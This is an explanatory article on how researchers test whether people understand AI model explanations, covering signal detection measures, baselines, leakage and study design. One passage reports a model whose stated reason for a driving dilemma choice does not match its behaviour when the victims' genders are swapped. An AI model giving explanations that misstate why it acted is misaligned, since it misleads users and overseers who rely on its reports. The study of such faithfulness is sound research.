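# Which human judgment tasks measure whether people understand a model explanation

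## What a judgment task can show about understanding

A model explanation is information meant to help a person understand what an AI model does. Explanations come in several forms. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studied text explanations, in which a language model uses a few sentences to justify its answer to a yes-or-no question. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it contributed to the output, and the user sees a colour overlay on the parts with high scores. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations of loan applications. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Researchers who study the inside of neural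 networks also write short descriptions of internal features, which are patterns of activity that appear when the input has a particular property.

Researchers test whether an explanation works by showing it to people and asking them to make a judgment. They may ask for a yes or no, a rating, a choice between two items, or a pick of the item that does not belong. A score of 70% does not mean the same thing in all of these formats. For about a century, psychologists have had a good account of what happens when a person makes such a judgment, and it helps explain why the scores differ in meaning.

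### Why asking people is not enough

The easiest test to run is to ask people whether they understood. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked this of 200 participants whose understanding they could also check. Each participant saw a series of curves with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether an AI would label each curve Class A or Class B. The AI was a simulation that followed a known rule, labeling a curve A if the relevant stretch had a peak and B if it had a valley. The highlighting showed participants where to look, but they had to work out what to look for. They practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then judged 20 more without it.

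For some groups, the researchers misplaced part of the highlighting, so that only 70% or 55% of it covered the stretch that mattered. These groups correctly predicted 54.4% and 52.5% of the AI's decisions, respectively, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet 40% and 37% of the participants in these groups agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how the AI works. Across all conditions, no self-rating had a correlation above .24 with accuracy.

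Hong and Roth found a similar gap with text. Their 28 volunteers predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanation. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

This also happens outside AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood zippers, can openers and other everyday things, write step-by-step explanations of how some of them work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

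Self-reports have some value. Baer and colleagues found that they correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43 in the group with fully accurate highlighting, and users are best placed to report that an explanation felt confusing. But a researcher who chooses between explanation methods on self-reports alone may well choose the wrong one. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), users consistently favour counterfactual explanations that name one specific change in their ratings, but several studies that tested users found that these explanations did not improve understanding.

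### A definition that a study can test

A person understands an explanation to the extent that it lets them distinguish what the model does from what it does not do. This working definition treats understanding as an ability. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) give the main argument for this approach in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*: a study can observe abilities, but it cannot readily observe the mental representations in which some philosophical accounts locate understanding. Of the six clusters of abilities they describe, the working definition uses predicting what the system will do. The others are recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, and intervening on, explaining and designing the system.

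It also fits an older proposal, forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) listed among their tests of explanations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In this test, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

The right answer in such a test is whatever the model did. If a moderation model misses an obvious threat, the right answer for that message is "not flagged", and a participant who answers "flagged" because the message is plainly a threat is wrong about what the model did.

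Nobody can understand a false explanation in this sense, however carefully they read it. The participants who saw misplaced highlighting may have read it correctly. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the reader or the explanation was at fault, and has to check the explanation against the model separately to find out.

The definition also leaves things out. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) separates "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. A prediction test measures enabledness and gives only indirect evidence of comprehension. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the 51 participants with fully accurate highlighting predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule afterwards, while nine described a wrong pattern and two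 reported none. This may be partly because an abstract shape is hard to put into words. Still, Speith and colleagues accept that people can learn to predict a system from its inputs and outputs without knowing how it works inside, so someone who needs engineers to repair a model should test whether they can repair it.

### One test in four formats

For example, a moderation model might flag some of the messages on a forum, with the explanation "The model flags threats aimed at a person." The researchers have a set of messages and a record of which ones the model flagged. It flagged "I know where you live, Sam, and I'm coming over," but not "This exam is going to kill me" or "Somebody should burn that stadium down," which is a threat but not one aimed at a person. Participants read the explanation and then judge messages without seeing the model's decisions.

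| Format | What the participant sees | What the participant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no task | One message | Did the model flag this message? |
| Confidence rating | One message | How sure are you that the model flagged it, from 1 (sure it did not) to 6 (sure it did)? |
| Two-way forced choice | One flagged and one unflagged message | Which of the two did the model flag? |
| Odd one out | Three messages, two of one kind and one of the other | Which message does not belong with the others? |

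All of these questions, including the rating, have a right answer, unlike "How well did you understand the explanation?", which has none even when people answer it on the same six-point scale. Choosing between two options doesn't always test understanding either. Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a "binary forced choice" in which people pick the better of two explanations, which measures their preference.

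The example also shows how a person can sincerely but wrongly believe they have understood an explanation. Suppose a reader takes "threat" to cover any hostile remark. If asked, this reader will report no difficulty, but will then say yes to several insults that the model did not flag. Such misreadings are common. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which users interpret explanations differently from what was intended.

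### Noisy impressions and a cut-off

Now suppose the message is "You'll regret this, Sam." The model might flag it. Signal detection theory describes how people decide in cases like this, where the evidence is informative but imperfect. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what might be footsteps and sees what might be a human outline. Under the theory, the brain combines these cues into one number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies because the fog varies and because the nervous system does not respond identically to the same thing twice.

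In the moderation study, the number represents how strongly a message strikes the participant as one the model would flag. A graph of how often each strength occurs has one bell-shaped curve for unflagged messages and another for flagged messages, which is further to the right if the participant has understood anything. The two curves usually overlap, since a violent joke between friends can feel more like a threat than a real threat that is politely worded. The spread comes partly from the messages and partly from the participant.

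Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. (In the standard version, both curves have the same standard deviation.) At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the participant cannot tell flagged from unflagged messages. At a d′ of 1, an average flagged message makes a stronger impression than 84% of the unflagged ones, and at a d′ of 2, stronger than 98%. By the working definition, an explanation helps people understand the model if reading it raises their d′.

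A participant who must say yes or no needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and says yes whenever their impression is stronger than the cut-off. Researchers usually measure the criterion, c, from the point halfway between the two curves, where c is 0. A negative c means that the participant says yes on weak evidence, and a positive c means that they need stronger evidence.

People's cut-off for saying yes depends on factors unrelated to how well they understood. Landy names two, how often a person expects the answer to be yes and how serious each kind of error seems. Someone who assumes that the model flagged most of the test messages will say yes readily, and so will someone who feels that overlooking a threat is worse than a false alarm. These factors can conflict. An airport screener has reason to demand strong evidence because bombs are rare, but also to act on weak evidence because missing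 one would be a disaster.

### Thurstone's version of the same model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone derived the same curves in a different way in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. People who compare the same two specimens several times sometimes change their verdict, so he reasoned that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. He gave each specimen a bell curve of impressions and assumed that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The distance between the centres of the two curves can then be calculated from how often the observer picks one specimen over the other. In the simplest version, his "Case V", all the curves have the same spread, which serves as the unit of distance.

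Thurstone's distance is therefore d′. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) treats the two quantities as identical because both rest on the same model of the judge's mind. The tasks differ in how the judge uses the impressions. A participant who sees two messages can compare one impression with the other, while a participant who sees only one message can compare that impression only with a private standard, called the criterion.

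Thurstone's curves are bell-shaped by definition. He thought of the psychological scale as an artificial construct and defined it as the spacing of items that makes the impressions of any one item form a normal curve. We can still test whether the spacing worked out from one item's curve agrees with the spacing worked out from another's, as the definition requires.

Equal spread is a more fragile assumption. In a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone drew three specimens of rising quality, each with a curve one and a half times as wide as the one before. The gap between the middle and best specimens is also one and a half times the gap between the poorest and middle ones, yet observers would prefer the better specimen equally often in both pairs, 71% of the time. If flagged messages vary much more than unflagged ones, a d′ that assumes equal spreads will misstate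 the distance between them in a similar way.

The idea that judgment is noisy is older than Thurstone. *Rediscovering the Past* credits it to Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the nineteenth century, and lists response bias as a later addition. That addition came from military engineering. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors in the 1950s, and their colleague Wilson Tanner applied it to human perception. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, used one theory to predict people's answers in both yes-no and forced-choice experiments with faint lights. David Green and John Swets wrote the classic account of the theory, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

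### What a percentage mixes together

Suppose the test contains 100 messages, half of them flagged, and two participants both have a d′ of 1. The first sets the cut-off halfway between the curves and can expect to say yes to 69% of the flagged messages and 31% of the unflagged ones, getting 69% of all answers right. The second is more willing to say yes and sets the cut-off one unit lower. This participant can expect to say yes to 93% of the flagged messages and 69% of the unflagged ones, getting only 62% of all answers right. Both distinguish the messages equally well, so the seven-point difference comes from response bias, a tendency to favor one answer whatever the message.

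The problem is worse if the researchers test only flagged messages. The participant who leans toward yes then scores 93% and the other scores 69%, while someone who never read the explanation and answers yes every time scores 100%.

The guessing rate also distorts percentage scores. This is the share of answers that a person who perceives no difference would be expected to get right. It is one half when choosing between two messages, one third when picking the odd one out of three, and one fifth when picking it out of five. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing in a two-way choice, but well above it with five messages. Some guessers will also score well by luck. In 20 trials of a two-way choice, about six guessers in a hundred will get 14 or more right.

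One way to correct scores for lucky guesses is to assume that each participant either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Christensen shows how to do the arithmetic but calls this assumption almost always unreasonable. In the signal detection account, a participant usually picks the wrong message because it made the stronger impression, not because they guessed. For the same reason, removing the guesses does not make formats comparable. The same d′ produces different percentages in different formats, even in some that share a guessing rate.

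Researchers want to measure sensitivity, which describes an individual before it describes a group. Thurstone modelled a single observer who judges the same pairs many times. He thought it safe to extend the model to a group in which each person judges once, provided that the group is "not split in some curious way". In the study by Baer and colleagues, the participants with fully accurate highlighting did split. Some predicted the AI's decisions very well and others stayed near 50%, so few scored close to the group's average of 69%. A single d′ computed from that average would suggest that the explanation helped everyone a little, when it had helped some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

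## Deciding what participants must tell apart

d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, so researchers have to choose the two kinds before they choose a response format, such as yes-no questions or ratings. Signal detection theorists call items of the target kind "signal" and the others "noise". In the moderation example, flagged messages were the signal and unflagged messages were the noise. There are at least three other ways to test an explanation, and a high d′ means something different in each.

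| Test | Signal | Noise | What a high d′ shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Inputs that get a certain output, such as "flagged" | Inputs that get a different output | The participant can predict the model on new inputs |
| Counterfactual simulation | Altered inputs that change the output | Altered inputs that leave it unchanged | The participant knows which details matter |
| True or false explanation | Explanations that fit the model's behaviour | Plausible explanations that do not | The participant can check an explanation against behaviour |
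| Feature recognition | Inputs that activate an internal feature | Similar inputs that do not | The participant knows what sets the feature off |

### Choosing the signal and the noise

In forward simulation, the model's recorded outputs supply the right answers, so the researcher's main task is to choose the noise items, which here are messages the model did not flag. Suppose an explanation says that the model flags hostile messages "aimed at a person". If the unflagged messages are all cake recipes, a participant who thinks the model flags anything hostile will score as well as one who understood the whole explanation. The test can distinguish these participants only if it includes unflagged hostile messages that are not aimed at a person, such as insults and threats against buildings. Because d′ depends on the test items as well as the participant, researchers who compare two explanations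 should use the same items for both.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see the model's output for one input and predict its output for an altered version. For example, they might learn that the model flagged "I know where you live, Sam, and I'm coming over," and predict whether it would also flag "I know where you live, Sam, and I'm coming over with cake." Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a different task, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used predictions instead because creative answers are hard to collect in large numbers. Predictions also have right answers, so researchers can compute d′ from them.

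*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes three mistakes in altering inputs. Changing only one detail at a time doesn't test whether people understand how the details combine. Inserting random words produces inputs that nobody would write. Changing an input too much tests knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. In one example, a model outputs the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help predict the model's answer, which depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors and avoided these problems by pairing real records, such as those of two patients who differed in at most two features.

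To test whether people can tell a true explanation from a false one, researchers must also show them some of the model's decisions. Otherwise participants can judge only whether the explanation sounds right, which may be almost worthless as evidence that it is true. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked people to rate the plausibility of language models' explanations and separately measured how often the explanations led to correct predictions. The two measures correlated at about .02. Noisy ratings can't explain this, since different raters' plausibility scores correlated at about .38.

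The same paper describes how to produce false explanations by making the model defend the answer it did not choose. Predictions based on these explanations matched the model's answers 38% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary explanations. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so 38% is worse than chance. These explanations would make good noise items because a careful participant could check what they imply against the model's decisions and find that it is wrong.

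Feature recognition works like forward simulation, except that participants predict the activity of one internal feature. If the feature is described as "deadlines in legal documents" and the noise consists of random web pages, a participant who noticed only the word "legal" will do well. Better noise would include contracts without deadlines and deadlines for school essays. Features also activate to different degrees, so researchers have to choose the level that counts as active. A participant with a high d′ knows what activates the feature, but may not know how the model uses it.

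Doshi-Velez and Kim's "binary forced choice" between two explanations does not test understanding, although they list it beside forward and counterfactual simulation. If 80% of participants prefer "The model flags threats aimed at a person" to "The model flags messages with a high hostility score", the other 20% have not made a mistake, so there is no signal for participants to tell apart from noise. The task would test understanding if the researchers knew that one explanation was false and gave participants enough of the model's decisions to find out which.

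### What people predict without an explanation

People can often predict a model's output without an explanation, because they assume that the model will do what they would do. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) showed participants 89 photographs and asked which of two labels, one of them correct for the photograph, an image classifier had given each one. The 41 people who saw no explanation picked the correct label 73% of the time, although the classifier had labelled only 30 of the photographs correctly. If the researchers had tested only those 30, these people might have seemed to understand the classifier rather well.

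Another 46 people also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced the classifier. They were about 14 percentage points more accurate than the people without heat maps at predicting its mistakes, but about three points less accurate on the photographs it had got right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, predictions were less accurate with the heat map than without it.

Only the gain in d′ can therefore be evidence that the explanation helped. If participants in the moderation study reach a d′ of 1.5 after reading the explanation, and similar people reach 1.2 without it, the explanation added 0.3. The other 1.2 comes from common sense about what a moderation model is likely to flag.

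Gains in accuracy are harder to compare. A rise from 60% to 70% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but in a yes-no task with equal numbers of each kind of item and unbiased participants, the first is a gain of 0.54 in d′ and the second a gain of 1.22. Other measures can rank the two rises in opposite orders. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) divides accuracy with the explanation by accuracy without it, which makes the rise from 60% look larger (1.17 against 1.12). Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which makes the rise from 85% look much larger (67% against 25%).

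Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none can't show that the explanation's content made the difference, because people may simply pay more attention when they have more to look at. Colin and colleagues therefore gave some participants heat maps computed from the image without using the model. These participants did slightly worse than the no-explanation group on two sets of images and slightly better on a third, so extra attention probably doesn't account for the much larger gains that some real explanations produced.

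With text, researchers can swap in an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. When Mayne and colleagues did this, the swapped explanations were nearly as useful as the originals. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the prediction errors and the swapped ones removed 31.7%. The predictors were again language models, but a study of people without this control could also wrongly credit the whole gain to what the explanations revealed about the model.

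### Explanations that contain the answer

If each test message came with its own explanation, participants who read "This message threatens Sam" would answer "flagged" without having learned anything about other messages. Researchers call this leakage. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a heat map that encodes only the classifier's decision. People could use it to predict every decision without knowing how the classifier works.

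Ordinary explanations often leak the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a language model guess the answers to questions from the explanations alone. By this measure, about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked the answer, and about 97% in another. In one example of a model's explanation, the model answered "exhaustion" to a question about what runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Hase and colleagues don't think leakage makes an explanation bad, but they correct for it by calculating the gain over the baseline separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averaging the two gains.

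Taking the explanations away before the test is simpler. Participants study examples with explanations, then predict the model's output for new inputs without any. But this also tests memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported that they struggled to retain what they had learned. The study in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated between training and testing to reduce this problem, while Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples during the test.

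Participants can keep some explanations in view while they answer. "The model flags threats aimed at a person" is the same for every message, so it can't reveal the answer for any particular one. In counterfactual simulation, participants can usually keep the explanation of the original input too, since they have to predict the output for a different input. However, that explanation will still reveal the answer if the change to the input is trivial.

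### Two experiments with a baseline

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine a no-explanation baseline with these precautions against leakage and guessing. They used two neural networks, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, and analysed 2,166 predictions.

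In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for edited cases, first without an explanation of its output for the original case and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the cases in the forward test, so anyone who ignored the model and always gave the true answer would have scored 50%.

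The study covered five kinds of explanation. LIME lists a few features of the input with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output. Prototype shows a similar case from the training data, Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that changes the output, and Composite combines the other four.

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 points (margin of error 8.8), and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6). No other gain was clearly above zero. Even these two gains could be due to chance, because they come from 20 overlapping comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 will look like a real effect even if no explanation helps. Some of the other explanations may also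 have helped by a useful amount that the study was too imprecise to detect, since the margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points.

Before recruiting participants, researchers can check whether an explanation contains the information people would need to answer correctly. Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, suggest training an algorithm on the same materials participants would see. If the algorithm can't learn to give the right answers, the explanation probably lacks that information.

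Colin and colleagues criticise Hase and Bansal's design because everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of any gain. In the forward test, participants also saw the training examples a second time. Colin and colleagues put each person in only one condition, which solves this problem but requires many more people (they tested 1,150).

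Hong and Roth kept the two-phase order in their January 2026 study. In the first phase, participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If participants had no bias toward yes or no, and GPT-4 answered yes half the time, d′ rose from about 0.58 to about 0.69. Practice could account for some of this small gain.

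Accuracy depended far more on the type of follow-up question than on whether participants had seen an explanation. Before they saw one, accuracy was 82% on questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% on questions that reversed an assumption, for example by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so participants were following some cue that usually led them to the wrong answer. The explanations raised the 36% score to 40%, and the largest gain for any type of question was six points. Among people, accuracy rose for five of the seven types of question, stayed the same for one and fell for one, although Hong and Roth's abstract describes the improvement as consistent for both people and language models.

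Hong and Roth report only overall accuracy. Without separate figures for the questions GPT-4 answered yes and those it answered no, readers can't tell how much the explanations changed participants' sensitivity and how much they changed their criterion. The paper is also inconsistent about which question the explanation concerned, which matters for leakage. The instructions to participants refer to the follow-up question, but the method description refers to the original one. The method description is probably right. GPT-4 had to end every explanation with its answer, so if the explanations had concerned the follow-up questions, participants could have copied the answers and scored far higher than they did.

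### Predicting without understanding

A person can predict a model well for the wrong reasons, which is the main objection to all prediction tests. Colin and colleagues used a classifier that had learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Someone who believes the classifier recognises the animals will predict it perfectly as long as every wolf stands in snow and every husky on grass.

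Using harder test items addresses much of this objection. For a husky in the snow, people who think the classifier relies on the animal will make a different prediction from people who know it relies on the background. Colin and colleagues made sure the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so knowing about dogs would not help. After three short training sessions, people who had seen no explanations predicted 63% of the classifier's decisions, while those who had trained with the most useful type of heat map predicted 84%. The heat-map group probably could not have done this without noticing the background.

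Altered inputs can also show that the explanation itself is wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue straight again.

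Better items narrow the gap between prediction and understanding but can't close it, since some wrong theories will give the right answers on any finite test. To test whether people understand how a model reaches its output, researchers can ask about that directly. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the step-by-step text that two models had written while solving simple maths problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to say which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, even though the text and the maths were easy to follow.

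Someone could fail this test while being right about which sentences the model used, because it measures whether people know which sentences the model could not do without. In one example, the problem given to the model says a sprint is 60 metres long, an early sentence of the model's text repeats this, and a later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would expect the later sentence to depend on the earlier one. The right answer is instead "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing that sentence changed what the model wrote and removing the early sentence about the 60 metres did not. But with that early sentence removed, the model could still read the number in the problem, so it may well have used the sentence when it was there.

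## Yes-no questions and the readiness to say yes

Most of these tests are easiest to run as a yes-no task, which sensory scientists call A-not A. In the moderation example, the model flagged half of the messages, and participants judge them one at a time in random order. A yes to a flagged message is a hit, and a yes to an unflagged message is a false alarm.

Researchers need only two numbers from each participant. The hit rate, H, is the share of flagged messages the participant said yes to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unflagged messages the participant said yes to.

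### From two rates to d′ and c

The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a share of the area under the standard bell curve, counted from the left, into a distance from the centre in standard deviations. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have this function built in (NORMSINV in Excel).

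Suppose a participant says yes to 84% of the flagged messages. Then 84% of the flagged curve lies above their cut-off, so the cut-off is one standard deviation below the centre of that curve. In general, the cut-off is z(H) below the centre of the flagged curve and z(F) below the centre of the unflagged curve, with negative numbers meaning above. Subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the two centres:

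d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The average of z(H) and z(F) is how far the cut-off lies below the midpoint between the curves. The criterion is this average with its sign reversed, so that people who say yes readily have a negative c:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For a participant with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 61%, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is 0.28. That gives a d′ of 1.0 and a c of −0.78. The table compares this participant with two others who have the same sensitivity.

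| Participant | H | F | Correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes readily | 90% | 61% | 64.5% | 1.0 | −0.78 |
| Unbiased | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Says yes reluctantly | 39% | 10% | 64.5% | 1.0 | +0.78 |

The two biased participants are equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. One expects the model to flag most messages, and the other expects it to flag few. Some researchers try to remove the bias by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list this among the scores that mix bias with sensitivity. Here the subtraction gives 38 points for the unbiased participant and 29 for each of the biased ones.

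Authors define c in different ways, so readers should check the definition before comparing studies. In Landy's example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the noise curve and gets +0.385, which looks like reluctance to say yes. Measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal curves, c is −0.20, a slight leaning toward yes. Other authors use the midpoint but leave the minus sign out of the formula, which reverses the sign of c.

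Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, which can be checked with graded answers but not with yes-no answers. If the assumption is wrong, d′ changes with the criterion. Suppose the unflagged curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the flagged curve has a standard deviation of 1.5 and a centre 1.5 higher. A participant whose cut-off is 0.5 above the unflagged centre will get a d′ of 1.17. If they become more cautious and raise the cut-off by 1, they will get 1.50. An explanation that only made people more cautious could therefore seem to have improved their understanding.

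### Missing and extreme rates

A test that contains only one kind of item can't measure d′. Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help people judge a model's answers, but show participants only correct answers, and participants accept 90% of them. Their d′ is 0 if they would also have accepted 90% of wrong answers, 1.0 if they would have accepted 61%, and 2.6 if they would have accepted 10%. Explanations that make every answer sound convincing would score well in this study.

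*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies of how people detect discrimination presented only a few scenarios, often just one, and rarely included cases without evidence of discrimination. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work that always had a deliberately wrong score, and told them that either a human or an AI had assigned it. This design can show whether experts correct wrong scores more under one label than the other. If they do, the label may have made them better at noticing errors or simply more willing to change any score. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a set that also includes accurate scores.

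Even when the test includes both kinds of item, a participant may say yes to all or none of one kind. The rate for that kind is then 100% or 0%, and its z-score is infinite. This happens often in short tests. For example, someone with a true hit rate of 90% has a 35% chance of saying yes to all ten items where yes is correct.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a hit, half a false alarm, and one trial of each kind before calculating the rates. Ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%. Its advocates recommend correcting everyone's scores, including those without extreme rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, corrected only rates of 0 or 1. Correcting less extreme rates makes little difference in long tests, where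 the d′ of Landy's observer drops from 1.17 to 1.15. With only ten items of each kind, the d′ of a participant with nine hits and one false alarm drops from 2.56 to 2.19.

The correction also limits how high d′ can go. A participant who makes no mistakes scores 3.38 on a test with ten items of each kind and 4.67 on a test with fifty of each, so high scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, recommends estimating sensitivity across several checking exercises because each exercise contains few errors.

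### Measures that do without z

Some researchers avoid the infinities by using A′ for sensitivity and B″D for bias, neither of which uses z. A′ is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell signal from noise and 1 for perfect performance. B″D runs from −1 (biased toward yes) to 1 (biased toward no).

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use signal detection to score the explanations of systems that recommend products such as films. A typical explanation claims that a film has a certain feature and that the user likes this feature. For the first claim, the signal is a feature the film really has, and mentioning the feature counts as a yes. Son and Bolton score the second claim in the same way and combine the two results into a measure called Veracity. They tried it on 30 film-feature pairs in each of four conditions. In the stricter of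 two versions, A′ for Veracity was 0.53 for randomly chosen features, about 0.87 when only one of the two claims was sure to be true, and 0.97 for explanations from an advanced method.

This checks whether explanations are true, so an explanation can score well even if nobody understands it. It also doesn't test whether the recommender used the feature. For example, a film may star an actor the user loves, but the system may have picked it because the film was popular.

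The formula for A′ in Son and Bolton's paper also seems to be wrong. When the false-alarm rate is higher than the hit rate, it has a plus sign where Stanislaw and Todorov have a minus. An explanation method that mentioned 20% of the features a film has and 80% of those it lacks would score 0.875 instead of 0.125, and so look good despite being wrong most of the time.

B″D has a different weakness. According to the documentation of the software package sdt-metrics, B″D is 1 for any participant with no false alarms, whether they had 1 hit out of 50 or 45 out of 50. The documentation suggests the log-linear correction, so researchers who switch to B″D to avoid correcting extreme rates may have to correct them anyway.

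### What moves the criterion

Signal detection theory gives the criterion that best balances a person's expectations against the costs of errors. Landy and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* both state the rule as a ratio of likelihoods. For c it becomes:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(share unflagged ÷ share flagged) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the cost of an error is how much worse it is than the right answer. If the model flagged 20% of the messages and both errors cost the same, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1 is ln 4, or 1.39. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the higher cost offsets the rarity of flagged messages, and the best c is 0. Landy reports that people usually move their criterion in the right direction, but not far enough.

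A test with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased participant. People who think that moderation models rarely flag anything will say yes too seldom unless the researchers tell them that the split is even or give them enough practice with feedback to notice. (*Represented but misread* (2026) used stated proportions to shift the criterion of language models.)

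The harm an error would cause can also change the criterion from one item to the next. Jakob and colleagues taught participants a rule for which employees deserved a pay raise, then asked them to flag a panel's decisions that might be biased. Wrongly denying a raise harms the employee, while wrongly granting one does not. This difference had a large effect on participants' response bias and only a small effect on their sensitivity. In the moderation study, people might say yes more readily to a threat against a child than to one against an adult, even if the explanation gives no reason to treat them differently.

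### Combining people with different criteria

When each participant has answered only a few questions, researchers can pool everyone's answers and calculate a single d′, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise doing this only for people with similar sensitivity and bias. The first and third participants in the table each have a d′ of 1.0, but pooling their answers gives a hit rate of 64.5% and a false-alarm rate of 35.5%, which lowers d′ to 0.74. The pooled c is 0, which hides both participants' biases.

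This can also create a false improvement. Suppose an explanation teaches participants nothing except roughly how often the model flags messages. Their criteria will move closer together, and the combined d′ could rise from 0.74 to 1.0 without anyone getting better at telling the messages apart. Calculating d′ for each participant before averaging avoids this problem. If a paper reports only the hit and false-alarm rates of whole groups, readers can't rule out a false improvement.

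### Equal accuracy with a different criterion

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for changes in criterion that accuracy scores had missed. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked without AI, and three received an AI recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The recommendations were prepared outputs from GPT-4, chosen so that 70% were right. Each person completed ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it.

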